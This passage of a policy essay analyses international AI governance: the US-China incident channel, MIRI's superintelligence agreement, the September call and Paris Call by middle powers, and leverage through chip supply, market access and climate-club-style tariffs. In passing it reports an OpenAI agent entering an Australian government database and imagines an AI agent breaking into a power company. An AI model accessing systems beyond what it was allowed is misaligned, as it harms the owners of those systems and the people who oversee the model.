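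The incident channel had also been promised but mostly not set up. Two months after the idea became public, official statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that American and Chinese negotiators had very little time in September and left the specific questions for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that does not report. Without those rules, each government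 can decide after an incident that it was not serious enough to mention.

### Objections to a larger bargain

Many people who favor talks want much less than MIRI does. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warned that joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information. They judged work on verification methods and shared protocols more suitable. This kind of cooperation doesn't require either government to believe that AI could cause human extinction or to trust the other with its best models.

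Even a modest exchange between the two governments could prevent a disaster. One country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, according to a contribution published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, an early message from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating. But the message would not make the next agent safer. Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

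MIRI could accept a modest start because its plan includes a staged path to the full agreement. The disagreement is over whether the later stages are desirable and how much time there is to reach them.

A more disputed possibility is that the United States sells China better AI chips in return for safety commitments. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research institute in Washington, wrote before Xi's visit that a good summit would strengthen American leverage and avoid strategic concessions. Selling advanced chips for a promise would fail that test, because the United States could not take the chips back if China broke the promise. Bessent similarly thinks that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls, including on foreign data centers where Chinese companies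 rent computing power.

A halt without any concession could leave China permanently behind, because the United States has about five times as much of the world's leading AI computing power. American controls that apply only to China also look more like an attempt to compete than a safety measure. MIRI's draft would put both countries' chips under monitoring instead of trading chips for promises. This is fairer than the present controls, but it would require far more of the United States than selling chips would.

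The choice of negotiators may still tie AI to trade. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and technology officials led the dialogue under Biden. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the new one is likely to lean more toward trade questions such as export controls. It helps that trade officials meet often and can offer each other concessions, but a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt talks about runaway AI.

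### Rules made by two for everyone

Other governments may object to joint sponsorship even if it works. The Executive Council that MIRI proposes would begin with two members, and other countries would face sanctions for breaking rules they did not write. A French or Indian developer could lose the chance to compete at the frontier just when the two leading countries had agreed to stop. Macron already worries that Europe will become a vassal of the superpowers, and some researchers have drafted an agreement under which middle powers would try to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to act.

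MIRI answers that the council reflects where the power already is, and that a larger body would respond more slowly. This argument has some merit, because 190 governments would take too long to agree on a response to a danger that develops in weeks. But responding quickly in a crisis doesn't require two states to control everything else. A charter could let the council act quickly in an emergency and still give all members a vote on the budget, the training limits and the eventual end of the halt.

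Third states could also resist by hosting data centers, hiding chips or recruiting researchers who want to leave the United States and China. The two powers would need third states' help to find secret AI projects, and governments that had helped write the rules would be more likely to give it. Drezner's theory predicts that smaller states give in when the great powers agree, but it is based mostly on rules that companies had to follow to sell abroad, and a secret AI project has nothing to sell until it succeeds.

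### A first step or a substitute

After the Washington summit, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the bilateral dialogue was closer to the American model and whether it could be enough for global AI governance. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He did not say that the dialogue was enough. China therefore treats the dialogue as an addition to a multilateral system. The United States rejects that system, so the dialogue may well be all the governance the Trump administration wants with China.

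The channel could develop into something larger. To use it, officials need a common definition of a serious incident, a record of past incidents and people who can judge new ones, all of which an international agency would also need. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow, and a definition that both Washington and Beijing accepted would be much easier for others to adopt than one written by either alone.

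The Cold War gives some reason for doubt. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. The agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened about ten weeks later. It proved useful, but it remained a line between two governments, which negotiated over nuclear inspection separately. A working line also helps only if both sides answer, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

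A private channel would also leave out countries that suffer AI incidents. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database in 2026, and the agreement between the United States and China would not oblige either government to warn Australia about a similar case. The two governments could fix this with little effort by sending a summary of each serious incident to the UN's scientific panel or to the affected country. If they keep the alerts to themselves, they will have the warnings they most want from an agency and less reason to fund its other work.

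## The view that middle powers can lead without the United States and China

Other governments can act before the United States and China agree. In autumn 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland, Canada and France tried to start international work on the safety of frontier AI, and some raised the possibility of a new organization. They were trying to use diplomacy to fill part of the role that a dominant state plays in hegemonic stability theory.

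### Three kinds of leadership

*Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991), by the political scientist Oran Young, gives middle powers some reason for confidence. It distinguishes three kinds of leadership among the individuals who help states reach agreements that would benefit them all. Structural leaders turn a state's resources into bargaining power, so that other governments gain by agreeing and lose by refusing. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to put a problem on the agenda, persuade others that it matters, invent a compromise and line up support for it. Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how negotiators understand the problem.

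Of the kinds of leadership Young describes, only structural leadership needs a great power, though a smaller state can have some if it controls something scarce, such as a machine that chipmakers cannot do without. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, had no such source of power, but he helped broker the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States also wanted strict limits, however, and could use its large market to press for them. Young did not claim that skill alone was enough, because he expected a successful negotiation to involve more than one kind of leadership.

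Applied to AI, the argument for middle-power leadership has five premises:

1. Skilled negotiators with good ideas can found an international organization without a great power behind them.
2. Middle powers have such people, and many states trust them more than they trust the United States or China.
3. Some of an agency's functions do not need the consent of either frontier AI state.
4. Middle powers gain enough from those functions to pay for them.
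5. Once the agency works, leading developers will cooperate with it, and the United States and China will have reasons to join.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the UN's scientific panel, which supports the first premise for a body that only studies AI. It is harder to tell how far other states trust middle powers, and that trust may depend on the subject. A government that trusts Norway to run a fair inspection might still prefer China as a source of cheap models. The third premise is true of scientific assessment, writing standards and developing test methods. Paying for this work also seems possible if a few members have an unusually large stake in it.

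An agency that did only those things could be useful even if the fifth premise were false. But it would limit frontier development only if American and Chinese developers changed what they do, and the most doubtful part of the argument is that they would cooperate.

### Støre and Stubb's call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI developers to arms manufacturers. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he told the news agency NTB "we" would have stepped in if the heads of three defense companies had said they were losing control of their products. Støre was already in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI. Three days earlier, he had been in Rovaniemi, Finland, with the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb.

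On 21 September the two leaders published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

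That institution would combine several functions of a central AI agency. But the leaders who signed the appeal promised only to support the idea of exploring it. They did not name a host country, set a deadline or offer money, and the appeal creates no secretariat or legal powers.

News reports disagree about the number of countries because the list kept growing. It began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The 20 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United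 Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 13 October there were more than 30, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

This came only eight days after Rovaniemi, and the first list was fairly varied, with countries from Africa, Asia and the Gulf as well as Europe. But Brazil and the rest of Latin America were missing, as were India, Japan, South Korea and France. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline. In Young's terms, Støre and Stubb had put the subject on the agenda and drawn attention to it, but they had not yet produced a design that other governments could accept or amend.

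### Carney's board and France's meeting

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the appeal. He had also spoken to other leaders about his idea for a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has a small secretariat in Basel and coordinates the work of financial regulators. Its recommendations do not bind its members, who decide whether to put them into national law.

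An AI board modeled on the Financial Stability Board would be cheap, and governments could set it up without negotiating a treaty. It could compare test results and draw attention to members that had not applied a standard. But the comparison is less encouraging for a coalition of middle powers, because the United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board. The FSB's recommendations matter partly because the largest financial centers usually adopt them.

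Carney's board is still a proposal, with no staff or budget. Canada also seemed unsure whether it wanted to be the sponsor. When reporters asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI safety, he talked instead about what Canada was doing at home.

France instead used an existing body, the Security Council. The French foreign minister chaired the Council's briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would make the technology a matter for the Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China took opposite positions in response.

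The briefing got foreign ministries to discuss loss of control over AI as a security problem, but a briefing doesn't commit anyone to action or create an organization. France has a permanent seat on the Council and a veto, which other middle powers lack, but it needed neither to call this meeting. The presidency rotates every month among all fifteen members, so a smaller state with a temporary seat could call one too.

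### From the September call to the Paris Call

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. They produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is longer than the September appeal, and developers as well as governments signed it.

Its first set of commitments covers testing. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks and loss of control. They will publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. They name an existing group for this work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

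The second set is about responsibility. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognize that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

The third covers warnings. Companies and governments want rapid alerts about serious incidents, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

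| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory before deployment, with sufficient access for evaluators | Developers support it where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Standards | Governments coordinate common standards | Developers follow standards that national authorities set or recognize |
| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers keep the ability to do so |
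| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Rapid alerts and agreed classifications |
| New international body | UN members explore creating an institution | Signatories explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Secretariat, budget or powers | None | None |

The Paris Call is more specific about developers than the leaders were in September, but more cautious about an agency. The leaders had described what a new institution might do, while the November signatories left open whether they needed any new mechanism. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The French version adds verification, which is one of the tasks for which a central agency would be most useful.

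### A much shorter list of governments

Only six countries signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had launched the September call. By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had also signed, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Fifteen of the 20 countries that had launched the September call had still not signed, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore.

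Neither text explains the difference, but timing may be part of the reason. Macron's declaration came out of a single meeting, and many of the 50 people there were executives or researchers, not heads of government. The signatories left it open to others, and three more countries signed within a day, so some governments may have needed longer to approve the text.

The Paris Call also sets out more for its signatories to do. A leader can support exploring an institution without changing domestic policy, but protecting whistleblowers, publishing evaluations and clarifying liability for cross-border damage could involve several ministries and perhaps new laws. If this made governments hesitate, a legally binding agreement would probably attract even fewer signatories. For now, the short list is not good evidence that support fell after September, because we don't know how many leaders Macron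 asked to sign.

### American companies without their government

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the United States did not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. The European developers Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs signed, as did Canada's Cohere. Japan's Sakana AI was on the first list of signatories but not on the one the Dutch government published the next day.

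The American signatures are the best evidence so far that leading developers might cooperate with an organization their own government rejects. A company can voluntarily give evaluators some access to its models. The promise about shutdowns also covers training and internal use, when outsiders usually cannot see what a model is doing. Companies would also rather deal with one testing framework than with a different one in every country.

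But the companies gave up very little. They will support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already allows some outside testing may not have to do anything new. They also promised to follow the safety standards of national authorities. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important authority is the American government, which could still stop them from working with foreign evaluators. The signatures make voluntary testing more likely, but they do not give a coalition of middle powers any right to inspect a data center in the United States or stop a release.

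### No duties and no agreed design

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks force, and the text contains no shared limits on risk. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they would be without the United States and China. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the calls for coordination in the September speeches at the UN. But in *Statement* (2026), he said he thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

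Supporters can answer that treaties often begin with declarations, as the Mine Ban Convention did. Some governments have already planned further work. On 12 November the United Kingdom and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI security, computing power and international governance, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs the Nordic and Baltic countries' digital cooperation in 2027, according to the Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

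The British government wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 covers far more of the world economy than a Nordic meeting, but the United States and China could each block the result, so the coalition would lose the main advantage of acting without them. The public repository of test results would be a better early sign of progress, because the signatories can build it themselves. If they cannot find the staff and money for that, they are unlikely to fund an inspectorate.

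Konstantinos Komaitis objects to the institution itself. He considers the September call's demands for testing and incident reporting essential, but he thinks countries should first build up their own ability to test AI, because otherwise governments will rely on evidence from the companies they want to regulate. He would then connect national expertise in a network, as separate organizations share responsibility for the internet. For example, one develops technical standards, and others manage internet addresses in their regions.

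His advice about national expertise is sound, since a central agency would have few experts to recruit if its members had none. The internet is a less helpful comparison, because a network that ignores the common technical standards has trouble connecting to the others, while an AI developer that skips a safety test can still sell its model. The internet also had a great power behind it, since the US Defense Department paid for the research that led to it.

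### Divided interests and dependence

Several members of the coalition want both to restrain frontier AI and to build more advanced AI of their own. France has Mistral, and Canada plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI unit invests in start-ups much as a venture capital firm does. These governments might support strict rules for the leading American companies but change their minds when one of their own companies approaches the same threshold.

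Middle powers also have disputes with each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) uses this case to argue against national self-sufficiency, which she thinks is unattainable in AI anyway. She recommends small coalitions in which each country contributes what it does best. These coalitions could also accept different national rules as long as the rules achieved the same level of safety.

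A small coalition of middle powers would help with standards, because members such as France and Canada could keep their own laws and still recognize each other's tests. Having national developers may even be an advantage, since a government can require them to follow the rules before it asks anyone else to. It is less clear that small coalitions would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities, because a country whose companies are far below the ceiling would give up the chance to catch up, even though the ceiling would not restrict those companies today.

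Dependence on the United States is a more immediate problem. Finland took part in the Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, according to the Finnish Government's *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026). American officials attacked the idea of global AI governance at the summit, and three months later Stubb helped launch a call for an international institution. Finland and most of the other European signatories also belong to NATO and rely on American military protection.

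Finland evidently thought it could do both, and so far it has been right. Nothing in the September call restricts an American product, and Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that the Trump administration will tolerate voluntary talks about testing. Nordic and Baltic ministers also worry about depending on too few suppliers of digital services, so dependence gives governments a reason to cooperate as well as to be cautious. If an agency asks them to refuse an American model, they will probably be too cautious to do it unless they can put pressure on the United States in return.

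### Whether to work with WAICO

Neither call mentions WAICO. Two of the countries that launched the September appeal, Kazakhstan and South Africa, are WAICO members, while most of the others have not joined. If the coalition had begun by demanding a common position on the organization, it might have lost some of its first signatories.

A one-page appeal can sensibly leave out the question of China's membership, but governments that write a charter will have to decide whether China can join and on what terms. If they exclude it, the new agency will look like a Western rival to WAICO, and developing countries would be harder to recruit. If they invite China while the United States stays away, Washington will have another reason to call the agency a threat, and some European governments may not want Chinese evaluators to see their test methods.

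The two organizations could divide the work. WAICO's strength is training and access to technology, while the middle powers are most interested in testing and incident reports. Kazakhstan and South Africa could help arrange this because they already take part in both efforts. For example, they could ask WAICO to use the same definition of a serious incident, which would not require any member to open a data center to inspectors. But the September call also includes a promise of access to expertise and evaluation for countries in every region. A new agency would have to pay for these services itself or accept that many of its intended members will get them from China.

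## What middle powers could use to bring in states that refuse

The Paris Call asked developers to do little that they were unwilling to do. A coalition that wanted to limit frontier AI would have to penalize governments that refuse or offer them something they want. People who think middle powers can lead believe such a coalition has enough to bargain with, which is doubted by those who think an agency needs a great power. The coalition's main assets are the machines and parts used to make AI chips, access to its markets, and the ability to impose trade penalties.

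### Machines, chips and memory

American companies design most AI chips but depend on foreign suppliers to make them. According to MIRI, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the tiny patterns on advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply optics, measuring equipment, wafers and chemicals.

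The Dutch government could restrict ASML's exports by requiring a license for each machine, spare part or repair visit, and then refusing it. Chipmakers such as TSMC buy ASML's lithography machines and use them to produce the processors that Nvidia and others design. American AI developers don't buy the machines themselves, so to reach them the Netherlands would have to stop supplying TSMC or persuade it to turn away American customers. Taiwan relies on American protection against China, and most governments don't recognize it as a state, so it is very unlikely to join a treaty that the United States opposes.

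The restriction would also take time to work. The times below are rough estimates, based on where each product enters the supply chain.

| What suppliers could withhold | Main suppliers | When AI developers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | ASML | After a year or more, because chipmakers keep using the machines they have |
| Repairs and spare parts | ASML | Within months, as machines fail |
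| Processors | TSMC | Within months, once stocks run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Within months, though Micron could still supply American buyers |

None of these measures would shut down an existing data center. MIRI expects chips outside a coalition to wear out or become obsolete, so a state without new supplies would gradually fall behind. However, its plan assumes that the United States and China are in the coalition. They already own most of the world's AI chips, so if they stayed out, they could train dangerous models before the shortage had much effect.

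### What ASML's position is worth

The Netherlands has already used much of its leverage over China, mostly at American urging. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and that the Dutch government restricted some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023. Further restrictions would therefore cover older equipment and repairs. The Netherlands could also offer to relax the controls, but that would bring it into direct conflict with the United States.

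Dutch control over these machines may be limited. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The United States already claims authority over some foreign equipment made with American technology.

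The bill would be costly for the Netherlands. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China might also retaliate. Its 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports, a response to American trade measures, hurt European companies too (Reiners, 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*).

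The Dutch response has been unusually firm. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. The government may consider countermeasures with the EU if it passes, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). American pressure can therefore push middle powers to work together. But the Dutch are defending their right to sell machines, whereas a coalition on AI safety would ask them to give up sales.

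The wording of the controls would affect the coalition's legitimacy. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the existing multilateral export control regimes do not single out countries, and warns that controls aimed at particular states weaken those regimes. A coalition could instead restrict sales to any country that refuses a common safety standard. The United States would still see itself as the target, but other governments would find this rule easier to defend than one that named it.

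### The European market

Middle powers can also set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell to their citizens, as the EU's AI Act already does. The Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based, and it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The fine for a violation can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

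Few other middle powers can enforce rules like these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found evaluation bodies in eleven of its twenty jurisdictions, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. Most of the strictest rules are also hard to police, because 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the dataset do not specify how to detect a violation.

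A developer can avoid European rules by staying out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research has nothing to withdraw from the market, and the EU AI Act does not cover military systems. Market access therefore gives Europe much more influence over products than over the secret or internal projects that worry supporters of an inspectorate.

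Government purchasing gives Europe another way to influence developers. According to Brookings, EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they spent 1 percent of that on AI from developers that met a common testing standard, that market would be worth €20 billion a year. Brookings proposes binding purchase commitments mainly to build up European, Japanese and Korean suppliers, but the same contracts could require independent testing. World trade rules limit how far governments can discriminate against foreign suppliers, with some exceptions for security.

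### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader use of market access. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not individual companies or models, if their laws and enforcement met international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialized chips to them.

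Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and the trade rules would then give others a reason to join. Certification could require a country to adopt both trade bans, so it could not get the benefits of membership while still trading freely with outsiders. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

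This approach does not require international inspectors in every laboratory, because national regulators would do most of the oversight. It also gives careful companies in poorly regulated countries a reason to lobby for better laws. If the United States were uncertified, OpenAI and Anthropic could lose foreign customers however well they tested their models.

The Financial Action Task Force is one of the proposal's models. Its public "gray list" and "blacklist" deter countries from ignoring its money-laundering standards, according to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025). The lists work because the task force's members include the largest financial centers, whose banks a listed country needs. An AI organization without the United States or China would instead be trying to exclude the largest AI suppliers.

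The import ban described in *International Governance of Civilian AI* would also be very broad, covering goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. Such a ban might be tolerable against a small country, but American AI already helps produce a large share of the world's software. A ban against the United States would come close to an embargo, and European companies would have to replace tools they use every day. A coalition could more plausibly start by banning frontier models and cloud services, which are easier to identify.

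### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied how trade penalties could persuade countries to join a climate agreement. In a simple version of his model with identical countries and no penalties, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. As a coalition grows, its members agree to deeper emissions cuts, so each has more to gain by leaving.

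In Nordhaus's club, every member adopts a minimum price on carbon emissions. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not need to vary with the carbon emitted in making each product.

Nordhaus tested a climate club in a model of the world with 15 regions, using 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 or $25 a ton, tariffs of about 2 percent were enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. At $50, it took a tariff of around 5 percent to get most of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

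One of his examples shows how the incentive works for the United States when all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States stays out | United States joins | Change from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | +7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | −8.6 | +35.5 | +44.1 |

Without tariffs, the United States benefits from other countries' cuts while spending almost nothing itself. If members impose tariffs on outsiders, the United States loses $15.6 billion in trade by staying out. If it joins, it gains $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

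Penalties work less well at higher carbon prices because joining the club costs more while the tariff on outsiders stays the same. A large country might choose a carbon price of $2.50 by itself when the club wants $25, or $10 when the club wants $100. Raising its price to the club's level costs much more in the second case, so the country may prefer to pay the tariff. By the same logic, a modest penalty might persuade a government to report AI incidents but not to stop its companies from developing more powerful models.

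### Which assumptions fail for AI

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he proposed changing trade law to prohibit retaliation. The United States would almost certainly retaliate against penalties over AI. He also assumed that tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, since a small tariff can make foreign suppliers lower their prices. A ban on American models or a refusal to sell chip parts brings no such gain and costs the coalition's own users and exporters money.

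His figures show how much these assumptions matter. Without the $36.7 billion from tariffs on others, the United States would lose $1.2 billion by joining and $8.6 billion by staying out. It should still join, but the advantage of joining falls from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. If the United States then recovered half of its $15.6 billion trade loss through retaliation, it would lose only $0.8 billion by staying out, less than by joining, so it would refuse.

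The value of refusing is also harder to estimate for AI than for carbon. Nordhaus assumed that each extra ton of carbon causes about the same damage, and he did not model a catastrophic threshold. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the next war may accept almost any tariff to build it first. Limits on dangerous AI are also a weakest-link good, so one state's refusal can defeat them, whereas one country's refusal to price carbon only makes climate change somewhat worse.

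Finally, a club can penalize violations fairly only if it can detect them. Anyone can check whether a country has a carbon tax, but it is much harder to see whether a company is training a prohibited model.

The EU already charges importers for the carbon in certain goods, and its institutions have repeatedly presented this border levy as a way to prompt other governments to act on climate change, according to *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma*. Nordhaus doubted that duties based on carbon content would bring many countries into an agreement, because most of a country's emissions do not come from the goods it exports. AI rules that apply only to exported products have a similar weakness, because they do not affect the models that developers keep at home.

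### A middle-power agreement against superintelligence

One group of researchers has drafted an agreement under which middle powers would use trade pressure and much harsher measures to push other states into a verification framework. This could be the framework in articles IV to IX of MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Unlike MIRI's plan, the draft agreement assumes that neither the United States nor China will lead.

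Members would begin with export controls on AI hardware and software and restrictions on AI services from outside the coalition. If a state continued dangerous research, all members would respond together according to a published scale:

1. Tighter export controls
2. Sanctions on particular people or organizations
3. Broad trade embargoes
4. Full economic isolation

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defense. Members would act together to make the penalties predictable and to spread any retaliation across the coalition.

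The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, governments could sign without entering a confrontation they were too weak to win. The EU and the United Kingdom together have about a fifth of the world's output but only about 6 percent of its people. Even with Japan, South Korea and Canada, the coalition would need India, which has joined neither the September call nor WAICO, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria to reach the population threshold.

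The drafters expect trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually each superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. This is possible, but only if the coalition survives its early years, when it is weakest, and the superpowers fear isolation more than losing the race.

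The researchers admit that economic penalties may fail if a superpower thinks superintelligence is close. They propose acting early and keeping stronger measures available. The threat of force is the least convincing of these measures. The UN Charter allows self-defense when an armed attack occurs, and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so attacking their data centers could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

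Delay also reduces the coalition's economic power. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. A superpower that can make more goods at home has less reason to worry about an embargo.

### Trading chips for access

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, wants middle powers to use similar leverage for a different purpose. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could make the United States economically and militarily dominant. It proposes that middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier models. They would get this access on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

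Forethought thinks middle powers need an alternative supplier of frontier AI to make this bargain credible, and that China is the only one. If the United States cut them off, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could also host data centers for frontier companies in exchange for guaranteed access, or invest in the companies once their shares are publicly traded. Hosting seems the most practical because it gives both sides something they want without a threat.

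Its later proposals are much more speculative. Middle powers might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centers if the United States broke the bargain. They might also insist that superintelligence refuse to help either great power crush other states. Forethought acknowledges that the second demand could require an irreversible transfer of power to AI and would be extremely hard to verify. If the United States were willing to accept either condition, it would probably have accepted inspections long before.

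The bargain also conflicts with the aims of a safety agency. Middle powers that trade chips for better models would help the United States develop AI faster and gain a stake in its success. Forethought says they could use their influence to press for a pause. But a government cannot easily use the same threat to get both access and a pause, because the United States might offer it access if it drops its safety demands.

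Brookings opposes any use of threats to withhold supplies, because it thinks they would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It recommends building alternatives so that no single supplier can cut them off. This approach is less risky and would protect middle powers from pressure, but it wouldn't give them much power to change American policy.

### The cost of confronting a great power

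A coalition would need to manage without American AI during a dispute, and the investment gap makes that difficult. Brookings reports that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. Five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's plan for up to seven large computing centers involves about €30 billion ($35 billion) in public and private money, about 5 percent of what those five companies may spend in one year.

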